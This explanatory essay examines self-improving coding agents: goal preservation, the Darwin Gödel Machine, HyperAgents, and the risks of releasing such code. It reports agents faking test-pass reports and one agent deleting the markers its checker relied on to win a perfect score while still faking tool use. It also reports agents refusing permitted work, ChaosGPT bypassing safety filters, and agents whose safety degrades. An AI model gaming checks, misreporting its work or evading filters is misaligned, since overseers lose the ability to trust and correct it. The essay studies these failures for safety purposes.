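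None of this yet gives developers a method they could apply to a working program. Demski and colleagues call even the improved theorems they hope for "woefully unrealistic". The October 2026 survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* describes existing results on goal preservation as conditional and about idealised agents. It treats as an open question how such requirements hold up when a program repeatedly revises its own improvement mechanism.

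### What Rice's theorem rules out

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem as proof that checking a self-modifying program is hopeless. The theorem is about what programs do, not how they are written. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves that way.

No procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will keep its goal. A developer could add an instruction to an approved program to run some calculation C and, if C ever finishes, start pursuing a different goal. The new program keeps its goal only if C runs forever. A perfect goal checker could therefore determine, for every calculation, whether it will ever finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

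A developer can use a checker that can't decide every case, as long as it rejects any edit it can't prove harmless. Such a checker will reject some harmless edits, but it can still block every harmful one. The developer can also restrict the program to kinds of edits the checker can handle. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) distinguishes between bounded and unbounded changes in a loop that tests each proposed change before adopting it. If the changes are unbounded, no such loop can guarantee both reliability and progress in every case, but in a bounded setting a developer can recover the guarantees by design.

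Schmidhuber points out, in discussing his own machine, that Rice's theorem covers functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. This is true but helps less than it seems to, because even a program with one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, too many to check one at a time. A program has to be designed for checking, with its goal in one place and only a few ways for an edit to reach it. Such checking is feasible for some programs, since engineers have proved that certain compilers and operating-system kernels behave as specified. But they had an exact specification to work from, and nobody has one for what a large language model will do with a prompt.

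### How small risks add up

Without a proof, a developer is left with a probability that each edit preserves the goal. Suppose this is 0.999, and that the edits are independent. The chance that the goal survives 1,000 edits is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.368

or about 37%. It drops below one half after 693 edits. The calculation has the same form as the one for many holders, since a single failure anywhere in the series is enough.

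| Chance that each edit preserves the goal | After 100 edits | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 36.6% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

To be 99% sure that a program keeps its goal through 1,000 edits, the developer would need a failure rate of about one edit in 100,000. That would be hard to show by testing, because establishing the rate with 95% confidence would take roughly 300,000 independent edits without a failure. However, only edits that could affect the goal count, and a program that mostly renames variables and fixes typos may make very few of those in a thousand.

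The 37% figure is an illustration, not a forecast, because real edits aren't independent, and later versions might correct earlier errors. Suppose each edit still has a 0.1% chance of losing the goal, but once the goal is lost, each later edit has a 1% chance of restoring it. The chance that the program has its original goal after 1,000 edits is then about 91%.

Restoring the original goal requires a check that the program can't alter, such as a person, a set of tests or a copy of the original instructions. If the program is the only judge, the argument at the start of this section works against restoring the goal, because a capable agent that has acquired the wrong goal will protect it. The chance of restoration then falls to about zero, and the figure goes back to 37%.

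Edits may also fail together because they pass through the same checker. If nine programs in ten have a perfect checker and the tenth has one that lets through a goal-changing edit once every hundred edits, the average failure rate is still 0.1% per edit. But about 90% of the programs keep their goals through 1,000 edits, and the rest almost certainly lose theirs. A developer who knows only the average can't tell which kind of program they have.

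If the edits are not independent, the chance of keeping the goal could be lower, because early edits may make later ones more dangerous. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement* warns that a revised improvement mechanism may relax its standards for accepting changes. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a less obvious way this could happen, in which a change improves performance now but damages the system's ability to learn from correction later. If such changes raised the failure rate steadily from 0.1% to 0.2% over the 1,000 edits, the chance of keeping the goal would fall from 37% to about 22%.

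The calculation also treats a goal as either intact or lost, but a goal might shift slightly with every edit. A checker that compares each version only with the previous one could approve a thousand changes of a tenth of a percent each and end up with an entirely different goal. Comparing each version with the original would reveal the drift, provided the checker can measure it.

### Programs with no goal to lose

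Change in a program's goals is hardest to measure when the program has no explicit goal, as is roughly the case for present-day coding agents. The scaffold contains instructions in English, the loop contains a benchmark score, and the model has tendencies from its training. None of these ranks every outcome as a utility function does. Such a program can behave very differently after a thousand edits without having abandoned a goal, because it never had one in the sense the theorems require.

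Omohundro's argument gives little reassurance about a program that starts with only a loose set of tendencies, since it has no definite goal to protect. Such a program also has less reason to resist when its developers try to correct it. But if Omohundro is right that self-improving systems tend to clarify their goals, the program could settle on a definite goal many versions later. If the people who approved it have stopped reading the edits by then, it would defend a goal that no one had examined.

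A program that starts with an explicit goal can lose it in a particular edit, and a developer who has kept the original can look for that edit. If the program never had an explicit goal, the developer can only give the old and new versions the same tasks and compare what they do, which leaves out any situation nobody thought to test.

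## Self-improving programs released since 2025

The self-improving programs that researchers have released use test scores, not proofs, to evaluate their own edits. The two best documented are the Darwin Gödel Machine (May 2025) and Meta's HyperAgents (March 2026), which is an attempt to remove a limit of the first. Jenny Zhang of the University of British Columbia is the first author of both papers.

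### Testing in place of proof

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a single coding agent and keeps its language model fixed throughout. The agent is deliberately basic and has two tools, one that runs commands and one that edits files only by overwriting them whole. In each of 80 rounds, an agent modifies a copy of its own code, and the program tests the copy.

The program keeps an archive of every copy that runs and can still edit code. In the experiment on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, only 51.3% of the copies passed this check. The program discarded the others, which were too badly damaged by self-modification to continue. A copy that passes stays in the archive even if it scores worse than its parent, because it may contain a feature that proves useful later. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower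 than their parents.

To choose the next parent, the program gives each agent a weight:

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its weight. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, while a childless agent that solves a fifth of them has a weight of about 0.047, so the program picks the better agent about ten times as often. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05 and the two are almost equally likely to be picked. The search therefore favours good agents without letting any one of them dominate.

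A separate model, OpenAI's o1, suggests each improvement. Its input includes the parent's logs and the benchmark's private tests for the task that the parent failed, so answers could leak into the agent's code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues read logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

Each new copy first attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. The strongest SWE-bench agents then attempt a set of 200. A good score is much easier to get than a proof, but it shows only that the copy solved those tasks.

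### What the Darwin Gödel Machine gained

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini. Much stronger models have since overtaken both, so these figures show how much the loop improved the agents, not what coding agents can do now.

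The edits were ordinary engineering. They let the agents view a few lines of a file and replace a single passage. Later versions made several attempts at a task and used another model to pick the best one.

The Polyglot result also shows a small winner's curse. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that the program used to compare agents, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so the 50 tasks weren't noticeably easier for it. Some of the gap may come from edits that happened to suit those tasks, and some from luck. The program also used the tasks behind the 50.0% SWE-bench score for selection, so that score may be inflated too.

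Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions of the program with one part changed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Starting agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full program | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Without the archive, the program made almost no progress, because one bad edit became the starting point for everything after it. Another version tested the effect of self-improvement by having the starting agent write every edit, so the agents got better but the editor didn't. That version still achieved roughly three-fifths of the full program's gain on both benchmarks. Self-improvement in the strict sense therefore contributed a substantial minority of the gain, and most of the rest came from ordinary trial and error.

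Even that share is uncertain, because the versions ran for the same number of rounds but on different budgets. A SWE-bench run of the full program took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000 in fees to model providers, while a run of the version with the fixed editor cost about $10,000. A fairer comparison would give the fixed-editor version another $12,000, although its progress had already slowed early in the run.

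Testing an agent on 60 tasks costs about $5 on Polyglot with o3-mini, compared with $350 on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testing all 80 agents in a Polyglot run would therefore cost at most about $400, not including the cost of writing the edits. Three Polyglot runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which suggests that the improvement is repeatable.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested whether the evolved scaffold would help a newer model by replacing the best SWE-bench agent's model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the program had never used. The evolved scaffold solved 59.5% of tasks, while the starting scaffold with the same model solved 19.0%. On Polyglot, however, the evolved scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. A scaffold that greatly helps one model may do little for another, and it's hard to predict which models will benefit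 without testing them.

### A perfect score for the wrong reason

The paper's most important safety result comes from a smaller experiment. When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command to run tests, followed by a fake report that they had all passed, without using the tool. The agent then treated its change as tested. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which worked on the program with the university researchers, counts these fake reports as a form of cheating on the reward. However, the fault was in the language model and didn't depend on self-editing.

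The researchers then asked the program to fix the problem. Every real tool call wrote markers into the log, and when the model faked a call, it tended to copy the markers into its own text. A checking function looked for these copies. An agent's score, averaged over three SWE-bench tasks, could reach 1 for avoiding faked calls and 2 if it also used tools properly throughout.

Over 150 rounds, the program produced some real improvements. Agent 96 scored 1.67, and its lineage had tried methods such as deleting fake tool calls from the output. Agent 114 got a perfect 2.0 after only two edits by removing the markers that the checker used to find fake tool calls, despite an explicit instruction to leave them alone. With no markers in the log, the model had nothing to copy and the checker found no fakes, but the model could still fake tool use.

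A program that can edit something its measurement depends on can raise its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The researchers had hidden the checking function from the agents, and found that the agents cheated this way more often when it wasn't hidden. Hiding it wasn't enough to prevent the cheating, because the markers were part of the agents' own code, which the agents could edit.

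The goal was badly specified, but it didn't change, and a program that preserved its goal perfectly could do the same thing. The loop selected agents for a high score from the first round to the last, and agent 114 had one. The researchers wanted an agent that didn't fake its tool use, but they had no direct way to measure that. Breaking the instruction isn't evidence of goal drift either, since nobody showed that the starting agent would have obeyed it more reliably.

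The researchers caught the problem because the archive records every change and someone read the relevant edit. It was easy to catch because the edit was short and a perfect score after two changes was suspicious.

### HyperAgents and the editable improver

No agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine can edit the instructions that o1 follows to diagnose a failure and propose a fix. People wrote those instructions for coding. The program also relies on the coincidence that an agent which gets better at coding gets better at editing itself, which isn't true of an agent that gets better at writing poetry.

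*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the whole improvement procedure inside the editable program. A "task agent" does the work, and a "meta agent" rewrites both the task agent and itself. The first meta agent's instructions are a single sentence telling it to modify any part of the codebase. The program has to work out everything else about how to improve, such as what to record and which failures to study.

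The agents can't change the tests, the task data, the language model, the number of rounds or (in the main experiments) the rule for choosing parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept these fixed partly for safety and partly to stop agents gaming the evaluation. They also kept the final test tasks away from the agents, but they acknowledge that an agent could still game the tasks it trains on.

On Polyglot, HyperAgents rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain comparable to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. It did much better on tasks other than coding. In one, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. The median score over five runs rose from zero to 71%, compared with 63% for an existing hand-built reviewer. In another, the agent writes the formula that rewards a simulated four-legged robot as it learns. After practising on formulas for walking, the agents had to write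 one that got the robot's body as high as possible, and most found formulas that made it jump instead of standing tall.

The starting score of zero is misleading because the first agent didn't put its answers in the required format, so part of the improvement was learning to use that format. A fairer comparison is with a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine whose instructions the researchers had rewritten by hand for the new tasks. That version scored 59% on paper review, and HyperAgents' lead over it wasn't statistically significant. HyperAgents roughly matched what a person could do by customising the improver, which is notable given how little it started with.

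The evolved meta agents also worked on a task they had not evolved on. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, froze them so that they couldn't improve further, and had them improve an agent that grades solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. In 50 rounds, the original meta agent achieved a median gain of zero. The evolved meta agents, starting from the same basic task agent, achieved a median gain of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, and all five runs gained at least 0.55. Transferring only the evolved task agent gave a median gain of 0.10. Most of what transferred was skill at improving agents, which had previously been hard to separate from skill at the task.

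That head start mattered less over a longer run. When the meta agents could keep editing themselves for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Progress also levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement, which fits these figures.

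The programs wrote tools for themselves, including a record of past scores and a memory for lessons learned. One paper-reviewing agent had started to accept 99% of papers and was right only 49% of the time. A bias check that the program had added to its own code flagged the problem, and a correction raised accuracy to 63%. A bad edit therefore doesn't always persist, but this recovery relied on a set of real conference decisions that the agent couldn't rewrite. There was no comparable standard for judging whether the agent had become less safe.

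In a preliminary experiment, the researchers also let the program edit its rule for choosing parents. Starting from random selection, it repeatedly reinvented a known method that favours high scorers but gives extra chances to agents with few children. The average test score was 0.49, compared with 0.43 for random selection and 0.53 for the hand-written rule, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The developers therefore decide which parts of the program stay fixed, and someone with the code can make those parts editable.

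### Other ways to edit a running program

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from a team at KAUST in Saudi Arabia, judges an agent by the performance of its whole clade (the agent and all its descendants) rather than by its own score alone, because an agent with a mediocre score may have excellent descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a theorem from the project that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the program has to estimate the value from the descendants it has already tested. The measure tracks productivity, not safety, so a lineage could score very well on it while becoming more dangerous.

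Gödel Agent inspects its own algorithm and replaces parts of it in the computer's memory while the program is running, a technique called monkey patching. It then calls its improvement procedure again, which it may also have changed. Ren and colleagues describe Live-SWE-agent as also changing while it runs, mainly by making new tools for the software problem it is working on. With either design, a reviewer who approves the files before launch hasn't seen the code that will eventually run. The Darwin Gödel Machine at least produces a finished version that someone could examine before using it for anything important.

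### Does safe behaviour survive the edits?

High benchmark scores don't show whether an agent still refuses dangerous requests. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied this problem in agents that improve by interacting with their surroundings, a broader group than programs that rewrite their own source code. They use "misevolution" for self-improvement with unintended and possibly harmful results, and they found it widespread, even in agents built on leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some agents became less safe as they accumulated memories. Others accidentally introduced security weaknesses when they created or reused tools.

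Both problems can arise from changes to the scaffold, even if the language model's parameters stay the same. An agent's memory becomes part of its model's input, so a note such as "finish the task quickly" might make the model less careful. A new tool might solve the task perfectly but also expose private files.

The released programs also build parts like these. HyperAgents gave itself a persistent memory without being told to, and the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its own editing tools. A self-improving program is therefore likely to develop the components in which Shao, Ren and colleagues found problems, though neither example shows that the program became less safe.

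Their findings are evidence that safe behaviour can decline, but not that goals change. An agent that accidentally writes an insecure tool may have the same aims as before. If an agent stops refusing dangerous requests, that is closer to a change of goal, though it may never have had a definite goal of avoiding harm. "Widespread" isn't a rate per edit, so the finding can't replace the illustrative 0.1% in the earlier calculation of how small risks add up.

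Zhang, Hu and colleagues monitored the performance and code changes of the agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced, and report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. A reviewer can easily find an edit that deletes a marker by reading the code, but it is hard to tell from code how a language model will respond to a slightly different prompt.

A more direct experiment would test the starting agent and its descendants after 20, 40 and 80 rounds on the same dangerous requests, all using the same model. It would then repeat the test on the version in which the starting agent writes every edit. If safety declined equally in both, the cause would be selection for benchmark scores. If it declined faster in the full program, self-improvement would be adding to the decline. The starting agents and controls needed for this experiment already exist.

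The loop could also select for safety directly if its evaluation included properties such as transparency, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest. Agent 96 shows that this kind of approach can work, but agent 114 shows the difficulty, since an agent might score well on any safety measure without being safe.

### What the teams published

Zhang, Hu and colleagues seem to have made the decision to release the Darwin Gödel Machine themselves. They state that sponsors and employers did not influence the decision to publish. They acknowledge that stronger coding agents could help people create harmful code, but judge that the benefits of the research outweigh the risks.

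The *Darwin Gödel Machine* paper and its repository provide nearly everything needed to repeat the work. The repository contains the main loop, the starting agent, its tools and prompts, and the code for running the benchmarks, and it links to the models' output from the experiments. The paper includes the edits that led to the best agents.

According to the paper's ethics statement, the code release will leave out any components that grant elevated system access. It will include a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) by default, other guardrails and clear documentation of intended use. The statement is in the future tense, although the paper's abstract gives the address of the released code.

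The repository fulfils part of the promise. Its setup requires Docker, which provides such a sandbox, and a prominent warning states that the software runs untrusted code written by a model. According to the warning, overtly malicious actions are highly unlikely, but the code "may still behave destructively", and users accept the risk. However, the front page has no section on intended use and doesn't repeat the paper's advice against using the agents in security-sensitive settings. All these precautions also depend on the person who downloads the code, who can edit it to remove the sandbox.

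More than 2,000 GitHub users have starred, or bookmarked, the Darwin Gödel Machine's repository, and at least one other group has built on it. The code for *The Huxley-Gödel Machine* is based on the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Its developers thank the original team for making that code public, and they kept the safety warning.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did much of the work on HyperAgents at Meta, which lists the paper under "open source" on its site and hosts the code in its research account on GitHub. The release includes the logs, prompts and evolved agents, so a user can start with an improver that has already evolved. The stated precautions resemble those for the earlier program: a sandbox without general internet access, time limits, complete logs and human oversight. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also attach the same warning about untrusted code.

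According to AI Productivity's *Meta Open-Sources HyperAgents, a Framework for AI That Rewrites Its Own Code*, HyperAgents has a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. If so, it isn't open source in the usual sense, because open-source licences allow use for any purpose. But anyone can still copy, run and change the program, and such a licence restricts businesses much more than it restricts careless hobbyists.

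The published version of the Darwin Gödel Machine needs accounts with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so either company could stop a customer from running that version. HyperAgents works with any model compatible with LiteLLM, according to documentation hosted by Mintlify, although its reported results all come from commercial models, mainly Claude 4.5 Sonnet for the self-editing. LiteLLM is a software library that connects programs to many different models, including ones that run on the user's own computer. A programmer could adapt the Darwin Gödel Machine to work with other models too by changing the code that calls the model.

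It is less clear how well either program would work without a commercial model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe their program as inherently limited by the model it uses. Even with Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing the edits, nearly half of the new SWE-bench agents could no longer edit code. A much weaker model might produce little except broken copies, but a stronger model that people can download would remove that obstacle.

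## What self-modification adds to the release decision

The teams behind the Darwin Gödel Machine and HyperAgents judged that publishing their code would do more good than harm, and nothing so far suggests that they were wrong. A more capable program may be harder to judge. The argument that the unilateralist's curse applies to it has six premises:

1. Several holders have the program or could write it.
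2. It takes only one of them to release it.
3. They are all trying to do what is best for everyone.
4. Their errors in estimating the value of release are at least partly independent.
5. Release may do more harm than good.
6. Nobody can undo it.

If these are true and each holder acts on their own estimate, harmful programs will be released too often, and more often as the number of holders grows. The curse can arise even when a release can be undone, but when it can't, each mistake is permanent.

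### How well the premises hold

Any program whose design is public probably has several holders. On 14 May 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that evolves algorithms by proposing changes and testing them. Six days later a programmer called codelion published a substitute, OpenEvolve. Google had released no implementation, as codelion (2025) pointed out in *Show HN*. On one test, packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii, AlphaEvolve had reached 2.635, and *OpenEvolve* (2025) reports 2.634.

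AlphaEvolve rewrites the programs its users give it, not its own loop, so it isn't self-improving code in the strict sense. The case is also limited evidence, because matching one circle-packing result is much easier than matching AlphaEvolve's work on Google's data centres. The most capable programs may stay with a few companies for some time. But even five holders are enough for the curse to apply, with a 57.8% chance that at least one releases a program whose true value, V*, is −1.

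One upload makes the code available, but people also need a model, computing power and some skill to use it. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* needed about 40 hours on eight H100s, expensive data-centre chips, to evolve its agent for the Polyglot exercises. Few hobbyists could repeat that, but they wouldn't have to if the releaser published the evolved agent along with the self-modification loop, as the HyperAgents team did.

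The assumption that holders want what is best for everyone is the least realistic of the six. Codelion wanted to experiment with evolving code and see whether DeepMind's results could be replicated. That is a perfectly ordinary motive, but it isn't an estimate of the common good. Companies also have profits to consider. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the release of AI models, not source code, and represents a private laboratory's payoff as

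U = π − χJ

where π is its profit, J is the harm to everyone and χ is the share of the harm that the laboratory takes into account. If χ is 0.1 and publishing brings a profit of 2, the laboratory will publish even if the harm is 10.

Self-interest can also prevent a release. Google kept AlphaEvolve on its own servers and offered it to cloud customers as a private preview in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025). It became generally available in July 2026. If holders are selfish or never consider the harm, there may still be too many releases, but asking them to correct for the curse won't help much.

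Holders may also make the same errors, for example if they all trust the scores that programs give themselves. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) cites experiments by Guo and colleagues in which programs gave themselves almost perfect scores while their performance on sealed tests stayed low or got worse. AI reviewers don't entirely solve this problem. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes an agent whose changes to its own code go through review, and acknowledges that reviewers built on language models can share the agent's blind spots.

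However, people also disagree about what the evidence means. The Attack Surface, a newsletter, reports that 20 of 25 interviewees ranked automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In a thread quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard instead wants to "open it up and democratize it as much as possible". Two holders with such different views could reach opposite decisions from the same test results, so it is reasonable to assume their errors are partly independent.

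Howard's view is also a serious objection to the premise that release may be harmful. He thinks a leading laboratory that uses its best model for AI research while obstructing others increases a dangerous imbalance of power. Published code has also helped safety researchers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues built part of their study, *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026), from the public code of OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. V* may well be positive for the programs released so far, in which case the curse did no damage. The argument requires only that some future programs be harmful and that holders be unable to tell reliably which ones.

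After releasing the code, a holder can still publish a fix or a warning, and most users may act on it. The effects may also be easier to reverse than the release itself, since someone can switch off an agent that is misbehaving on their laptop. This is a good reason to worry less about programs whose failures are visible and local, but it is less reassuring about failures that nobody notices until the program has been running for months.

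### Judging a program by its first version

A holder can test only the version they have, but the consequences of release also depend on every version that descends from it. An experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues shows how an edit can pass every test and become dangerous later. They started with correct programs that check a user's permission before acting, then had three language models repeatedly edit the programs to run more efficiently.

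A program can save money by storing the result of a permission check and repeating the check only when the user's access token (a digital pass) gets a new version number. This worked in all the initial tests. After four generations, the researchers changed the environment so that a permission could depend on another one further up the chain. Somebody could now withdraw the upstream permission without changing the token's version number. The edited program would find the version number unchanged and continue an action it was no longer allowed to take.

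All 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol passed the initial tests, but 22 were unsafe under the new conditions. The original programs remained correct because they checked the permission every time. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended instead to fail by refusing work they were allowed to do, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct.

The researchers chose the change in the environment, so 22 out of 24 isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in practice. The models doing the editing also stayed fixed, which made this simpler than full self-improvement, and no program acquired a new goal. But a holder who tested the GPT-edited programs before the change would have approved them, and that approval would no longer have been valid a month later.

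Old approvals can also keep a bad version running. In a second experiment, the researchers let two existing search programs choose from archives of edited versions. Using scores from before the change, the programs kept selecting an unsafe version in 22 of 48 runs, even though each affected archive contained a correct one. After the researchers refreshed the scores, every run selected a version that was correct on the expanded test set, though separate tests still found unsafe behaviour in three of the 48. A holder's decision to publish is like one of the old scores, because it stays in effect even if the program or its surroundings change.

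The capabilities of a lineage are hard to predict too. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to evolve a scaffold that raised the model's score on 60 SWE-bench tasks from 68.3% to 78.3%. The same scaffold raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 45.0% to 75.0%. A holder who tested the scaffold only with Qwen before releasing it would have seen a gain of 10 points without knowing that it could give another model a gain of 30.

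In the model of the curse, this extra uncertainty makes the errors larger. Suppose the standard deviation of a holder's error rises from 1 to 2. The chance that at least one of five holders releases a program with V* = −1 then becomes

P = 1 − F(1/2)^5 ≈ 84.2%

compared with 57.8% before. This is an illustration, and nobody has measured how much larger the errors really are. It keeps the earlier assumptions about holders and their errors, and treats the program as equally harmful in both cases. If the errors about the tested version and about its descendants are independent of each other, their variances add. A total standard deviation of 2 then means that holders are about 1.7 times as uncertain about the descendants as about the version they tested, since 1² + 1.73² ≈ 2².

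The result depends heavily on whether holders make different mistakes about the descendants. If all five make the same mistake about them and differ only in how they judge the tested version, the chance of release is about 53%, slightly lower than with the smaller errors, because the shared mistake is as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic, and when it is very pessimistic nobody publishes. Self-modification therefore makes the curse worse only if holders disagree about how the descendants will turn out. They probably will, since there is so little evidence about long lineages.

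### What recipients do with the code

Releasing the code gives everyone who downloads it several decisions of their own. They choose whether to run it, what goal to give it and whether to keep its safeguards. If 200 people download a program and each has an independent 2% chance of removing a particular safeguard, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%

The chance passes one half with only 35 recipients. The 2% figure is invented, but 200 recipients is a modest number for a popular project.

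Removing a safeguard doesn't necessarily lead to disaster. A user might delete the sandbox because it is slow, then run the program on a spare computer with nothing valuable on it. But people do sometimes choose bad goals, even as a joke. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how, a month after GPT-4's release in 2023, an open-source project bypassed the model's safety filters and turned it into an agent called ChaosGPT, with instructions to "destroy humanity". ChaosGPT compiled research on nuclear weapons and posted tweets to try to influence people, but it was too weak for its goal to matter much.

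It may also be impossible to find out who made the choice. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes an attack on its author by an agent that ran on software called OpenClaw. He considered whether the person running the agent had ordered the attack or had written a general instruction to retaliate into the agent's "soul document", and he complained that there was no way to trace that person. A releaser cannot warn the person running a harmful agent without knowing who they are.

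Recipients of self-improving code also choose the rules by which the program accepts changes to itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found 14 cases in which the running program and both of its proposed replacements failed the tests. A rule that kept the current program until a better one appeared left the system unsafe in all 14, while a rule that went back to the original program made it safe each time. The first rule sounds sensible, so a careless recipient could easily choose it.

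A careful holder would already include all this in their estimate of V*, so the 98% isn't an additional risk to multiply by the chance of release. It makes V* lower, and harder to estimate, than if only the holder ever ran the program. The calculation also leaves out how recipients affect each other. Once somebody publishes a version without the safeguard, everyone else can download it instead of working out how to remove the safeguard themselves.

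Removable safeguards are still worth including. In Commey's model, they deter some opportunistic users, although sophisticated users can remove them. If better defaults reduced the chance of removal from 2% to 0.2% per recipient, the chance that at least one of the 200 recipients removed the safeguard would fall to about 33%. This wouldn't be enough if a single unsafe copy could cause a disaster, but it would help a lot if the harm depended on how many people ran unsafe copies.

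### Harm from a combination of programs

Two programs that are safe separately may be dangerous together. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe a hypothetical case. Group A has deployed a powerful AI system that manages an online service for developing machine-learning programs. The system lacks only one important cognitive ability that it would need to transform the world in a way nobody could stop. Group B then releases an open-source algorithm, which Group A's system learns about and uses to acquire the missing ability.

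Nobody tried to make the combined system safe, because nobody set out to build it. Critch and Krueger say neither group is solely responsible, and they compare the gradual build-up of such ingredients to pollution.

The original model of the curse treats the value of a release as fixed, so it doesn't cover programs whose value depends on what else has been deployed. Suppose Group A's system and Group B's algorithm are each worth +1 alone but −3 together. Both groups could estimate the value of their own program perfectly and still cause a disaster. To avoid this, Group B would need to know what Group A had deployed, which Group A may have kept secret.

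Critch and Krueger recommend assessing which combinations of public algorithms and hardware could be dangerous. This would be a lot of work. If there are already 100 public programs, a new one creates 100 new pairs and 4,950 new groups of three. Most could be ruled out immediately, but someone would still have to decide which ones to examine.

Self-modification makes the case more plausible because the system can add the missing part itself. With ordinary software, a programmer has to notice the new algorithm, decide that it is useful and write the code to connect it, so at least one person has a chance to object. A self-improving program that can read public code could find, evaluate and connect the algorithm without anyone noticing.

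The *Mendel Gödel Machine* already does something like this on a small scale. One of its operations shows an agent how an agent from another lineage attempted the same task, and the first agent then edits its own code to reproduce whatever worked. The full program scored 93.2% on 60 Polyglot tasks, but only 74.6% when the researchers removed this operation. The lineages all came from the same starting agent and the researchers arranged the exchange, so this is very far from Group A's system finding Group B's algorithm. But it shows that a program can gain a good deal from what another lineage has learned without a person transferring it.

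### Where the curse matters most

In a 2016 reply to Bostrom and colleagues, Armstrong accepted their argument but thought that society already manages the curse in many areas. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, he wrote, because later stages of development exist to find such dangers. A market also benefits when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people think are worthless. One person's excessive optimism does little harm if somebody else can stop the project later.

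He said holders should take the curse seriously when there is a small chance of an extreme disaster, when regulation is weak, or when the technology is new. He thought that future AI would meet all three conditions, but that the AI of 2016 did not.

Self-improving code clearly meets the condition about new technology. Regulation before release is also weak, because strangers can run an uploaded program without anything like a drug trial first. Armstrong considered a new technology less risky if its manufacturer could control any problem, or if regulators could quickly get rid of it. A company can shut down a program it runs on its own servers, but a developer who has published the source code has no way to shut down other people's copies.

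Of Armstrong's three conditions, the chance of an extreme disaster is the one in doubt. A program that fixes bugs inside a sandbox is unlikely to cause such a disaster, so its holders have much less reason to worry about the curse than the other two conditions suggest. A program that could keep improving itself outside a sandbox, or supply something a more powerful system lacked, would be more likely to cause one. Armstrong's conditions include no test for when a program has become that dangerous, and its holders may disagree about it.

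### When one release makes less difference

A release matters less if companies can cut off the model that the program uses, but users may be able to run a model themselves. *Mendel Gödel Machine* published its code and evolved its agents with a Qwen model that people can download and run on their own hardware, so no company could stop someone from trying the same thing. The agents' score on the Polyglot tasks rose from 50.8% to 93.2%, which shows that a self-improving coding agent can make large gains without a commercial model. Each reported result comes from a single budget on a fixed set of 60 tasks, so other runs might do less well.

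Even a program that uses commercial models may be hard to cut off. Ouroboros can edit its own code and choose which companies' models it connects to. If one provider blocked it, it might be able to switch to another, though each new provider could also block it. Its developers argue that such agents need controls that stay in force however the agents change themselves, but anyone who receives the code can remove those controls.

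A weak program also has less potential to get out of control, whatever happens to its goals. Critch and Krueger wrote in 2020 that the AI systems of the time were too limited to threaten human survival, and current coding agents may be as well. But a better model can make the same scaffold more capable, and models have improved quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in March 2024 the company's models could do software tasks that take people about four minutes, and two years later they could do tasks that take 12 hours. An old scaffold doesn't always help a new model, though, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's results on Polyglot showed.

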